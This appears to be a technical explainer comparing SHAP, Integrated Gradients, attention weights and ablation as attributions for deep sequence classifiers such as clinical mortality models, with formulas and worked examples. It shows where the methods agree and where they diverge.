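# SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Attention Weights and Ablation as Explanations of Deep Sequence Classifiers: Where They Agree and Disagree

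## Sequence classifiers and four ways to score their inputs

A sequence classifier is a model that takes an ordered series of items and assigns the whole series to a class. For example, a hospital model might take one patient's diagnosis codes, medication orders and laboratory results in time order and output the probability that the patient will die during the stay. Each of these entries is a token. In a text classifier the tokens are words or pieces of words, and in a classifier of movement data they are sensor readings. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built similar hospital models from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Their models use diagnosis codes and laboratory events to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

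A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 80% will want to know which entries in the record account for it. She cannot work this out from the parameters of a deep network, which are too many and too entangled. An attribution method scores each input token by how much it contributed to the prediction. Four kinds of score are widely used: SHAP, Integrated Gradients (IG), attention weights and ablation. They often rank the same tokens differently, partly because they measure different quantities. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all of these methods rely on assumptions, and that a ranking means little to a reader who does not know which assumptions produced it.

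### From a sequence to a class

Three architectures dominate, and all of them begin by turning every token into a vector of numbers, its embedding.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent model, which means it processes tokens in order. At step $t$ it combines the embedding of token $t$ with the previous state $h_{t-1}$ to produce a new state $h_t$. Learned gates control how much old information the model keeps at each step. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second pass from the end of the record to the beginning. In the simplest design, a final layer uses the last state to produce a score for each class.

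A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence. Each filter computes a response from a window of a few neighbouring tokens, say three or five. A pooling step then summarises each filter's responses, for example by keeping only the largest, and the final layer uses these summaries to classify the sequence. The order of tokens within a window affects the response, but pooling discards most of the information about where the window was in the sequence.

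A transformer processes all positions at once. Each layer computes a new vector for each position by taking a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions and applying a non-linear transformation. The model computes the weights, called attention weights, for each input from the similarity between positions. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel with different parameters. Many transformer classifiers add a special token, CLS, to the sequence and pass only its vector from the last transformer layer to the final classification layer.

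Every layer of a transformer has attention built in. In an LSTM, attention is an optional single layer between the hidden states and the output, and designers can put the same layer on top of a convolutional network. A plain recurrent or convolutional classifier has no attention weights to compare with the other three scores. StageNet, a recurrent model used by Fan and colleagues, has no attention layer, so to study attention they trained a variant with one, StageAttn, and a standard transformer. Their attention-based method could score only six of the nine combinations of model and task. StageAttn is a different model from StageNet, so its attention rankings are not direct evidence about StageNet. On ketoacidosis, StageAttn's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.057, compared with 0.168 for StageNet.

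### Shapley values and SHAP

Here, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the record, $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$, and $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input that stands for "absent". The score may be a probability or the raw number that the model converts into one. Attributions for the two can differ, so a study should say which it uses.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. Here the players are tokens. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

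$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The bracket is the change in the score when token $i$ joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of adding tokens in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The value is therefore an average over orders.

Suppose a record has two entries, a high glucose reading and an insulin order. The predicted risk is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with glucose alone, 0.20 with insulin alone and 0.80 with both. Glucose adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Insulin adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between the predictions for the full and empty records. This property is called completeness. Lundberg and Lee (2017),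 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy. They proposed Shapley values as a common standard for attribution, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), partly because they have this property.

The definition does not specify $v(S)$. Most networks cannot run with a token missing, so something has to replace it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, describe the simplest rule, which gives every absent token its baseline value. The marginal rule averages over replacements drawn from other records, regardless of the remaining tokens. The conditional rule draws only replacements that fit the remaining tokens. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but approximated it with the marginal rule because the conditional rule is hard to compute.

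The choice between the marginal and conditional rules can change which inputs look important. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. The marginal rule avoids this but feeds the model combinations of values that no real patient would have. For finding out which inputs a model relies on, the marginal rule is safer. The conditional rule suits other purposes, such as detecting whether a model has picked up a protected characteristic through its correlates.

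Exact computation is out of reach for most sequences, since a record of thirty tokens already has over a billion subsets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which tokens were present. The coefficients are the estimates. They converge on the Shapley values because the regression weights a subset of $s$ tokens out of $n$ by

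$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With four tokens, subsets of one or three get weight 0.25 and subsets of two get 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly full records count most. The empty and full records get infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two records. KernelSHAP works with any architecture because it needs only the model's outputs, but it has to run the model a great many times. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 of their mortality predictions would take about 300 hours.

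DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal activations. It extends an older method, DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) sets out the main rule, which treats the whole change in a unit's output between baseline and input as that unit's contribution. The rule divides this contribution among the unit's inputs in proportion to each input's change multiplied by its weight. Repeating this from the output back to the tokens takes about as long as one backward pass. The division is exact for a linear network and an approximation for any other. The paper also shows that scores should be computed against each baseline separately and then averaged, whereas the original version averaged the baselines first.

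KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP therefore have different kinds of error. KernelSHAP's scores for the same prediction vary slightly between runs, and this variation shrinks as the number of samples grows. DeepSHAP with a fixed set of baselines gives the same scores on every run, so any error in them is also repeated.

The baseline also affects interpretation, because the same prediction can have different scores that are each correct for their own baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a high mortality prediction for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex drove the prediction when the baseline was the general population, but they stopped mattering when the baseline was men over 60, and the prediction no longer looked like an obvious cause for concern.

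### Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

The gradient of the class score with respect to an input says how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. As an attribution it has a known defect. Take $f(x)=x$ up to $x=1$ and $f(x)=1$ beyond it. At $x=2$ the function is flat and the gradient is zero, though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this case to motivate Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradient along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

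$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. IG satisfies completeness for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, as the usual ones are.

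In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points approximates the integral, with one gradient computation per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5% of $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, though an LSTM-based translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total against this difference and raising $m$ if the two are far apart. The check detects numerical error but not a badly chosen baseline, since attributions add up correctly for every baseline.

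Unlike pixel values, words and diagnosis codes are discrete, with no point halfway between "insulin" and nothing. IG therefore runs on their embeddings, and the analyst sums the results over the dimensions of each embedding to get one score per token. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all zeros. They acknowledge that this vector matches no valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Other studies use the embedding of the padding token, which is added to short sequences to bring them to a common length.

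GradientSHAP removes the dependence on a single baseline. Its basis is the method of expected gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

GradientSHAP averages gradients over many draws. Each draw picks a random baseline from a set $D$, often the training data, then picks a random point on the line from that baseline to the input and takes the gradient there. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that if $D$ contains only one baseline, GradientSHAP is a noisy estimate of plain IG. Despite its name, GradientSHAP converges on an average of IG scores, which equal the Shapley values behind KernelSHAP only for certain functions,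 such as linear ones. Checking whether GradientSHAP agrees with IG is therefore close to checking one method against itself.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

In an LSTM with attention, a small scoring function rates each hidden state, and a softmax turns the ratings into positive shares that sum to 1. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, study the standard form, which in its simplest version is

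$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)},\qquad s_t=u^{\top}\tanh(W h_t),\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Here $u$ and $W$ are learned parameters. The final layer takes only the summary vector $h_\alpha$ as input. The raw score for class $c$ is $\theta_c\cdot h_\alpha$, which equals $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta_c\cdot h_t)$, where $\theta_c$ are the parameters for that class.

In that last expression, the contribution of position $t$ is the product of the attention weight $\alpha_t$ and $\theta_c\cdot h_t$. Only the second factor determines the sign and depends on the class. A state with weight 0.6 adds almost nothing to the score if $\theta_c\cdot h_t$ is near zero, and a heavily weighted state may lower the predicted class's score. The weight alone cannot show either effect. Attention weights are the same whether one is explaining a prediction of death or of survival, whereas SHAP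 and IG scores on a two-class probability change sign between the two.

An LSTM's state at the glucose reading also holds information from earlier entries, so a high attention weight at that position may reflect a diagnosis some lines above. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a token can affect the output of such a model through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well as through attention. Jain and Wallace included a simpler encoder in which each $h_t$ depends only on its own token, so the weight on $h_t$ can be assigned to that token.

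Transformers need an extra step, because they have a matrix of attention weights for each head in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and in the examples they show, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. By then every position held a mixture of many tokens, so attention to a position no longer meant attention to a particular word. Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input:

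$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

$\bar A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each position's previous vector forward alongside the new mixture. The CLS row of $R$ contains one score per token. Each score is the sum, over all paths from CLS down to that token, of the product of the weights along the path. If the attention weight from CLS to glucose is 0.6 in layer 2 and the weight from glucose to insulin is 0.4 in layer 1, both weights are halved, and that path adds $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ to the score for insulin.

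Rollout follows the attention weights and ignores everything else the layers do to the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout, like raw attention, gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. Gradient-weighted attention fixes this by multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of the class output with respect to them. Fan and colleagues used it as their attention-based method, so their results do not carry over to raw weights or to rollout.

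### Ablation

Ablation is the most direct of the four: remove part of the input, run the model again, and record the difference. For a single token this is leave-one-out, and for a whole input category $G$, such as all medication orders, it is group ablation:

$$\Delta_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i}),\qquad \Delta_G=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus G}).$$

In the two-entry record above, removing glucose lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.20, and removing insulin lowers it to 0.30. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.60 and 0.50. They sum to 1.10, more than the 0.70 drop from removing both, because each score includes the part of the risk that needs both entries. Repetition has the opposite effect. If a record holds five similar glucose readings, removing any one may barely change the risk, and only group ablation detects the large change from removing all five.

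A token's score is positive if the token supported the class and negative if it counted against the class. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82 for a bidirectional LSTM, which means that erasing it made the correct label more probable. Scoring the correct label is useful for finding errors, but explaining a prediction, right or wrong, calls for scoring the predicted class. Jain and Wallace use an unsigned version, half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. It suits a comparison with attention, which is also unsigned, but it can give the same score to a word that supports the class and a word that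 counts against it.

Ablation needs only the model's outputs, and leave-one-out takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ tokens. However, the user must decide what removing a token means. Jain and Wallace delete the word, which moves its neighbours together, while Abnar and Zuidema replace it with a token for "unknown word". Either way, the resulting input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, and part of the measured change may then be due to that. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two summary scores often used to judge the other methods, are also forms of ablation and have the same problem.

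| Score | Access needed | Signed | Depends on the class | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Yes | Yes | Average change in the class score when the token joins a subset of the others |
| DeepSHAP | Activations and weights of every layer | Yes | Yes | A fast approximation of that average |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Yes | Yes | The token's part in the change of the score along the line from one baseline |
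| GradientSHAP | Gradients | Yes | Yes | The same, averaged over many baselines |
| LSTM attention | An attention layer | No | No | Share of one hidden state in the summary vector |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | No | No | Share of the attention paths from CLS that end at the token |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | Yes, unless made absolute | Yes, unless summed over classes | Effect of removing one token while the rest stay |
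| Group ablation | Outputs only | Yes, unless made absolute | Yes, unless summed over classes | Joint effect of removing a whole category |

### Faithful, plausible, local, global

A physician will probably find a ranking that puts glucose first for a ketoacidosis prediction convincing, whether or not the model used glucose. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more convincing highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation. They argue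 that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation.

Implausible scores can be valuable as signs of spurious correlations. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a convolutional network that sorts questions by type of answer, they found that the name "charles" was a trigger for the yes/no class, though nobody would consider it a good reason to choose that class. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against calling a whole method faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies and so will always have counterexamples. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

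Even a perfectly faithful score describes only the model. A large positive score for an insulin order means that the order raised the predicted risk. Whether insulin raises the patient's actual risk is a causal question about medicine, and Sarpong and Commey list confusing the two among the main sources of misreading in high-stakes uses.

All four scores are local, meaning that each explains one prediction for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a population. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$, the coefficient is a global measure and the product $\beta_i x_i$ is a local one. For deep models, a global ranking usually comes from averaging local scores over many records, and the result again depends on whether the scores keep their signs. A drug that adds 0.3 to the predicted risk of half the patients and subtracts 0.3 from that of the other half has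 a mean score of zero and a mean absolute score of 0.3. Similar choices arise when summing token scores by input category.

### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different methods are in different units. For example, a SHAP score may be a change in probability, while an attention weight is a share of 1. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 24 of them said that the values are not directly comparable. Studies therefore compare how the methods rank the inputs, normally by the absolute value of the score.

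Kendall's tau takes every pair of tokens and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite order and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If one method ranks four tokens A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is $(5-1)/6=0.67$.

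Top-$k$ overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of tokens that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings, divided by $k$. It ignores order within the top $k$ and everything below it. For the same two rankings, the top-2 overlap is 0.5, since only A is in both sets, and the top-3 overlap is 1. The top-3 result is not far above chance, since two random rankings of four tokens have an average top-3 overlap of 0.75. For $n$ tokens, the overlap expected by chance is $k/n$, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret without the sequence length.

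A weakness of tau on long inputs is that it depends almost entirely on the order of tokens that neither method ranks highly. The hospital notes that Jain and Wallace used for a diabetes task average 1,858 tokens, which makes about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 1% of those pairs include any of the ten highest-ranked tokens. Two methods could therefore agree perfectly on those ten and still have a tau near zero. The practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten.

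## What mathematics says about when the scores agree

One can compare SHAP, IG and leave-one-out exactly on functions small enough to work out by hand. Suppose all three use the same single baseline, and removing a token means setting it to its baseline value. Each token then has a variable that runs from 0, its baseline value, to 1, its actual value. For a word, this variable moves the whole embedding. The class score of a record with $n$ tokens is then a function on an $n$-dimensional cube, and each corner of the cube is the record with some tokens present and the rest absent.

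SHAP depends only on the model's scores at the corners, where each token is either present or absent. Leave-one-out uses only $n+1$ of these scores, those of the full record and of the $n$ records that lack one token. IG depends on the gradient along the straight line from the empty record to the full one. Because the methods use different information about the model, they need not agree unless the function is simple.

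### Additive models

The simplest case is an additive model, in which each token makes its own contribution and the contributions add up:

$$f_c(x)=k+\sum_i g_i(x_i).$$

Replacing token $i$ with its baseline value lowers the score by $g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i)$, whichever other tokens are present. This difference is the leave-one-out score. It is also the Shapley value, which averages the token's effect over all orders of adding tokens, because the effect is the same in every order. Integrated Gradients gives the same difference because the gradient with respect to $x_i$ depends only on $g_i$, and the method integrates it from $x'_i$ to $x_i$. The three scores are still equal if all three methods average over the same set of baselines.

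Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that any complete method must produce these scores on an additive function if it treats a sum of functions term by term and gives zero to inputs that a function does not use.

Additivity also makes the scores easier to use. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that if the model is additive, a plot of a patient's SHAP score for age against age traces how the prediction would change with age. Otherwise, a change in age can also shift the SHAP scores of all the other inputs, and the plot for age alone is misleading.

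Deep sequence classifiers are rarely additive. An LSTM multiplies states by gates and a transformer multiplies vectors by attention weights, so the effect of one token usually depends on the other tokens.

### Redundancy, conjunction and saturation

In the examples that follow, the baseline is 0 and every input is 1 unless stated otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ be two entries that establish the same fact, say a diabetes diagnosis and an insulin prescription, and let $c$ be an unrelated laboratory result:

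$$f=a+b-ab+0.2c.$$

Either $a$ or $b$ alone adds 1 to the score, and having both adds nothing more. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.2. For SHAP, $a$ adds 1 if it comes before $b$ and 0 if it comes after, which averages to 0.5 over all orderings. For IG, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 along the diagonal and also averages 0.5. SHAP and IG therefore both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, ranking the laboratory result last, while leave-one-out ranks it first.

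Now suppose the model responds only when $a$ and $b$ occur together:

$$f=ab+0.6c.$$

Removing either one eliminates the whole joint effect, so leave-one-out gives 1, 1 and 0.6. SHAP and IG split the joint effect and give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. This time leave-one-out ranks $c$ last, while SHAP and IG rank it first.

A single formula covers both examples. Write $\Delta(T)$ for the pure interaction of a group of tokens $T$, the part of the score that appears only when all of $T$ is present and that no smaller group accounts for. For a group of one, it is the effect of that token alone. Then

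$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\Delta(T),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}.$$

Leave-one-out gives every member of a group the full interaction, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. In the redundant model, $a$ and $b$ each have an effect of 1 alone and their interaction is −1, so each token scores 0 under leave-one-out and 0.5 under SHAP. In the conjunction, neither token has any effect alone and the interaction is +1, so each scores 1 under leave-one-out and 0.5 under SHAP.

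Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build on this idea to give a general account of disagreement. They trace it to how scores handle interactions and dependence between inputs, and prove that two scores that treat absent inputs the same way can differ only through interactions. They also propose splitting the data into regions to remove some of the disagreement. One of their examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is either −1 or 1. Over the whole population, the effect of $x_1$ on its own averages to zero, though its effect is large once $x_2$ is taken into account. If the analyst splits the data by $x_2$, the term becomes $3x_1$ in one half and $-3x_1$ in the other, and the scores for $x_1$ agree within each half. The drawback is that the analyst gets one explanation per region instead of one for the whole model.

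Redundancy can also arise from the output scale alone. Suppose two tokens each add 3 to the logit, the raw number that the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability, and the baseline logit is 0. The model is additive on the logit scale, so every method gives each token 3. But the probability is $\sigma(6)=0.998$ with both tokens and $\sigma(3)=0.953$ with one. Removing one token lowers the probability by only 0.045, although the two together raised it from 0.5 to 0.998. SHAP and IG applied to the probability give each token 0.249.

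This can reorder tokens as well as shrink their scores. Suppose one token adds 2 to the logit, another subtracts 2.5, and the rest of the record adds 5. The negative token ranks higher by absolute size on the logit scale. On the probability scale, removing the positive token lowers the output by 0.065, while removing the negative one raises it by only 0.010, because the probability is already close to 1. Ablation scores measured in probabilities will therefore tend to understate the evidence against the predicted class when the classifier is confident.

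### When IG equals the Shapley value

SHAP and IG agreed in the first two examples because both functions are linear in each input separately. Squaring one input is enough to make the scores differ. For $f=ab^2$, each input adds 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first, so SHAP gives 1/2 and 1/2. IG averages the gradients $b^2$ and $2ab$ along the diagonal, which gives 1/3 and 2/3.

The reason lies inside the cube. Guillermo Owen showed how to extend any set of corner values to the interior by letting each token be present independently with a given probability and taking the expected score. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this multilinear extension as

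$$F(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl[\prod_{j\in S}z_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-z_j)\Bigr]v(S),\qquad \phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The second formula is IG applied to $F$, so the Shapley value is always the IG score of the multilinear extension of the model's corner values, which can differ from the model itself. For $ab^2$, the corner values are 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so $F=z_1z_2$. The two functions agree at every corner but differ in between. At the midpoint of the diagonal, $F$ is 0.25 and the model's score is 0.125.

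Sun and Sundararajan proved that SHAP and IG agree for every baseline and input if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. In the multilinear part, no input is raised to a power above one. The two methods can still agree at a particular baseline when the function does not have this form. For example, they agree on $a^2b^2$ when the baseline is zero. With baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, SHAP gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1.5 and 2.5, while IG gives them 1.17 and 2.83.

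Shapley values can also be linked to IG by dividing each input into small steps and treating every step as a separate player. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes how the Shapley value of these steps approaches IG as the steps shrink, because random routes through a fine grid concentrate around the diagonal. With two half-steps per input, the scores for $ab^2$ move from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.42 and 0.58, about halfway to the IG scores.

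Networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, are piecewise linear and generally fail the condition. A small one can compute the minimum of two inputs. With inputs 5 and 1, IG gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, which is the only one with a nonzero gradient along the line. Single-baseline SHAP gives 0.5 to each, because the minimum stays at zero until both are present. (*The many Shapley values for model explanation* prints 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, which its own formula does not produce.)

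| Function and input | Leave-one-out | SHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-ab+0.2c$ at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| $ab+0.6c$ at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| $\sigma(3a+3b)$ at (1, 1) | 0.045, 0.045 | 0.249, 0.249 | 0.249, 0.249 |
| $ab^2$ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| $\min(a,b)$ at (5, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| $(a+b)^3$ at (5, 1) | 215, 91 | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

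*The many Shapley values for model explanation* proves a uniqueness theorem for each of single-baseline SHAP and IG, so axioms do not settle which of the two is right. The lists of axioms differ in one entry. Single-baseline SHAP satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if a function never decreases as an input increases, raising that input never lowers that input's score. IG satisfies proportionality, which means that if a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. IG therefore divides the 216 in the last row in the ratio 5 to 1.

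DeepSHAP can differ from both Shapley values and IG. For $abc$, those two methods give each variable 1/3. According to the same paper, DeepSHAP gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network first multiplies $a$ by $b$, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it first multiplies $b$ by $c$. DeepSHAP can thus rank the variables differently in two networks that compute the same function.

### Attention weights and contributions

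Suppose an attention layer gives weights 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions whose vectors have dot products of 0 and 5 with the class parameters. Their contributions to the score are $0.9\times0=0$ and $0.1\times5=0.5$, so ranking the positions by attention weight gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution.

Nothing in a transformer prevents this. A layer computes its attention weights from "query" and "key" vectors and then applies them to separate "value" vectors, each with its own learned parameters (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). Later layers transform the result again.

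The heavily weighted first token matters a great deal, because it draws attention away from the second. If each position's vector depends only on its own token, deleting the first token makes the softmax assign all the weight to the second, and the score rises from 0.5 to 5. The leave-one-out scores are then −4.5 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, and the Shapley values, with an empty sequence scored as 0, are −2.25 and 2.75. If the analyst instead sets the first token's vector to zero and leaves the weights unchanged, the measured effect is zero. Whether attention agrees with ablation can therefore depend on how the ablation treats the weights.

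### Choosing a baseline

Methods that share a baseline can agree on a ranking that depends on that baseline. For $f=2a+b$ with both inputs at 1, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and ablation all give $a$ a score of 2 and $b$ a score of 1 when the baseline is zero. If the baseline value of $a$ is instead 0.9, perhaps because most patients have a high value, all three give $a$ 0.2 and $b$ 1, which reverses the ranking.

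Methods that use a baseline also give a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline value. Hospital models often rescale laboratory results so that 0 is the average. With a baseline of zeros, an average potassium reading then scores zero, even if the model treats it as strong evidence that the patient is stable.

This can be useful when it is deliberate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who cannot become younger but may be able to finish school. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. When there is no obvious baseline, the paper suggests averaging over random ones. Sarpong and Commey list other options suited to particular data, such as a paraphrase of a sentence, or a protein sequence with the same isoelectric point (the acidity at which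 a protein carries no net charge). Scores computed from different baselines measure different things, so a comparison of methods that gives them different baselines cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the baseline.

### Correlated inputs

Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores when inputs are independent, but they can rank correlated inputs differently, even when the model is additive. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the model $f=x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both inputs are 0 in half the records and 1 in the other half.

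When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the inputs share the difference of 0.5. Under the marginal rule, fixing $x_2$ doesn't change the expected prediction, so $x_1$ gets the full 0.5. Under the conditional rule, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so whichever input comes first in the order gets 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 0.25.

Adding an independent input makes marginal and conditional SHAP disagree about which input matters most. Let $f=x_1+0.8x_3$, where $x_3$ is also 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and let all three inputs be 1. Marginal SHAP gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.4, so $x_1$ ranks first. Conditional SHAP gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4, so $x_3$ ranks first and $x_2$, which $f$ does not use, ties with $x_1$ for second.

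Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is right in principle, as well as easier to compute. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they represent. Setting one input by hand leaves the others with their usual distribution, which is what the marginal rule assumes. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional rule but right to approximate it with the marginal one, and attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately make SHAP worse. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the application. They prefer the marginal rule for a credit-risk model, where the goal is to learn what the model does, and the conditional rule for biological discovery, where the goal is to learn which measurements carry information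 about the outcome. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes a similar position and notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software for tree models default to the marginal rule.

The size of the effect varies. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a simulation in which four variables together explain 88% of the variance in an outcome. Switching from marginal to conditional values lowered the share of one variable, D, from 0.66 to 0.50. It raised the share of a correlated variable, G, from 0.11 to 0.25, which moved G from a tie for second place to second place alone. A third version, which averages only over orderings consistent with an assumed causal structure, put G first at 0.48 and gave D 0.26. On ordinary tabular datasets, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaced marginal sampling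 with draws from each record's nearest neighbours and found moderate changes in the rankings. In its synthetic test with correlated inputs, marginal sampling identified the truly interacting pair more accurately than nearest-neighbour sampling did.

The conditional rule is also hard to apply to long sequences, because it needs other records that share the tokens already present, and few records share more than a few. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes the extreme case, in which every value in a record is unique in the data. Fixing any one value then leaves only that record, so the first input added is assigned all the credit. Averaged over every order of adding inputs, the scores are equal, whatever the model does. In the paper's diabetes example, a linear model of disease progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional SHAP gave all seven nonzero scores.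 Smoothing, which counts similar records as matches, reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

### Attention flow and the game behind a Shapley value

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout. It treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and finds the largest flow the network can carry between the input tokens and the output position. The flow along a path cannot exceed the capacity of its narrowest pipe, so the path that added 0.06 to insulin's rollout score can carry up to 0.2, the smaller of its two halved weights.

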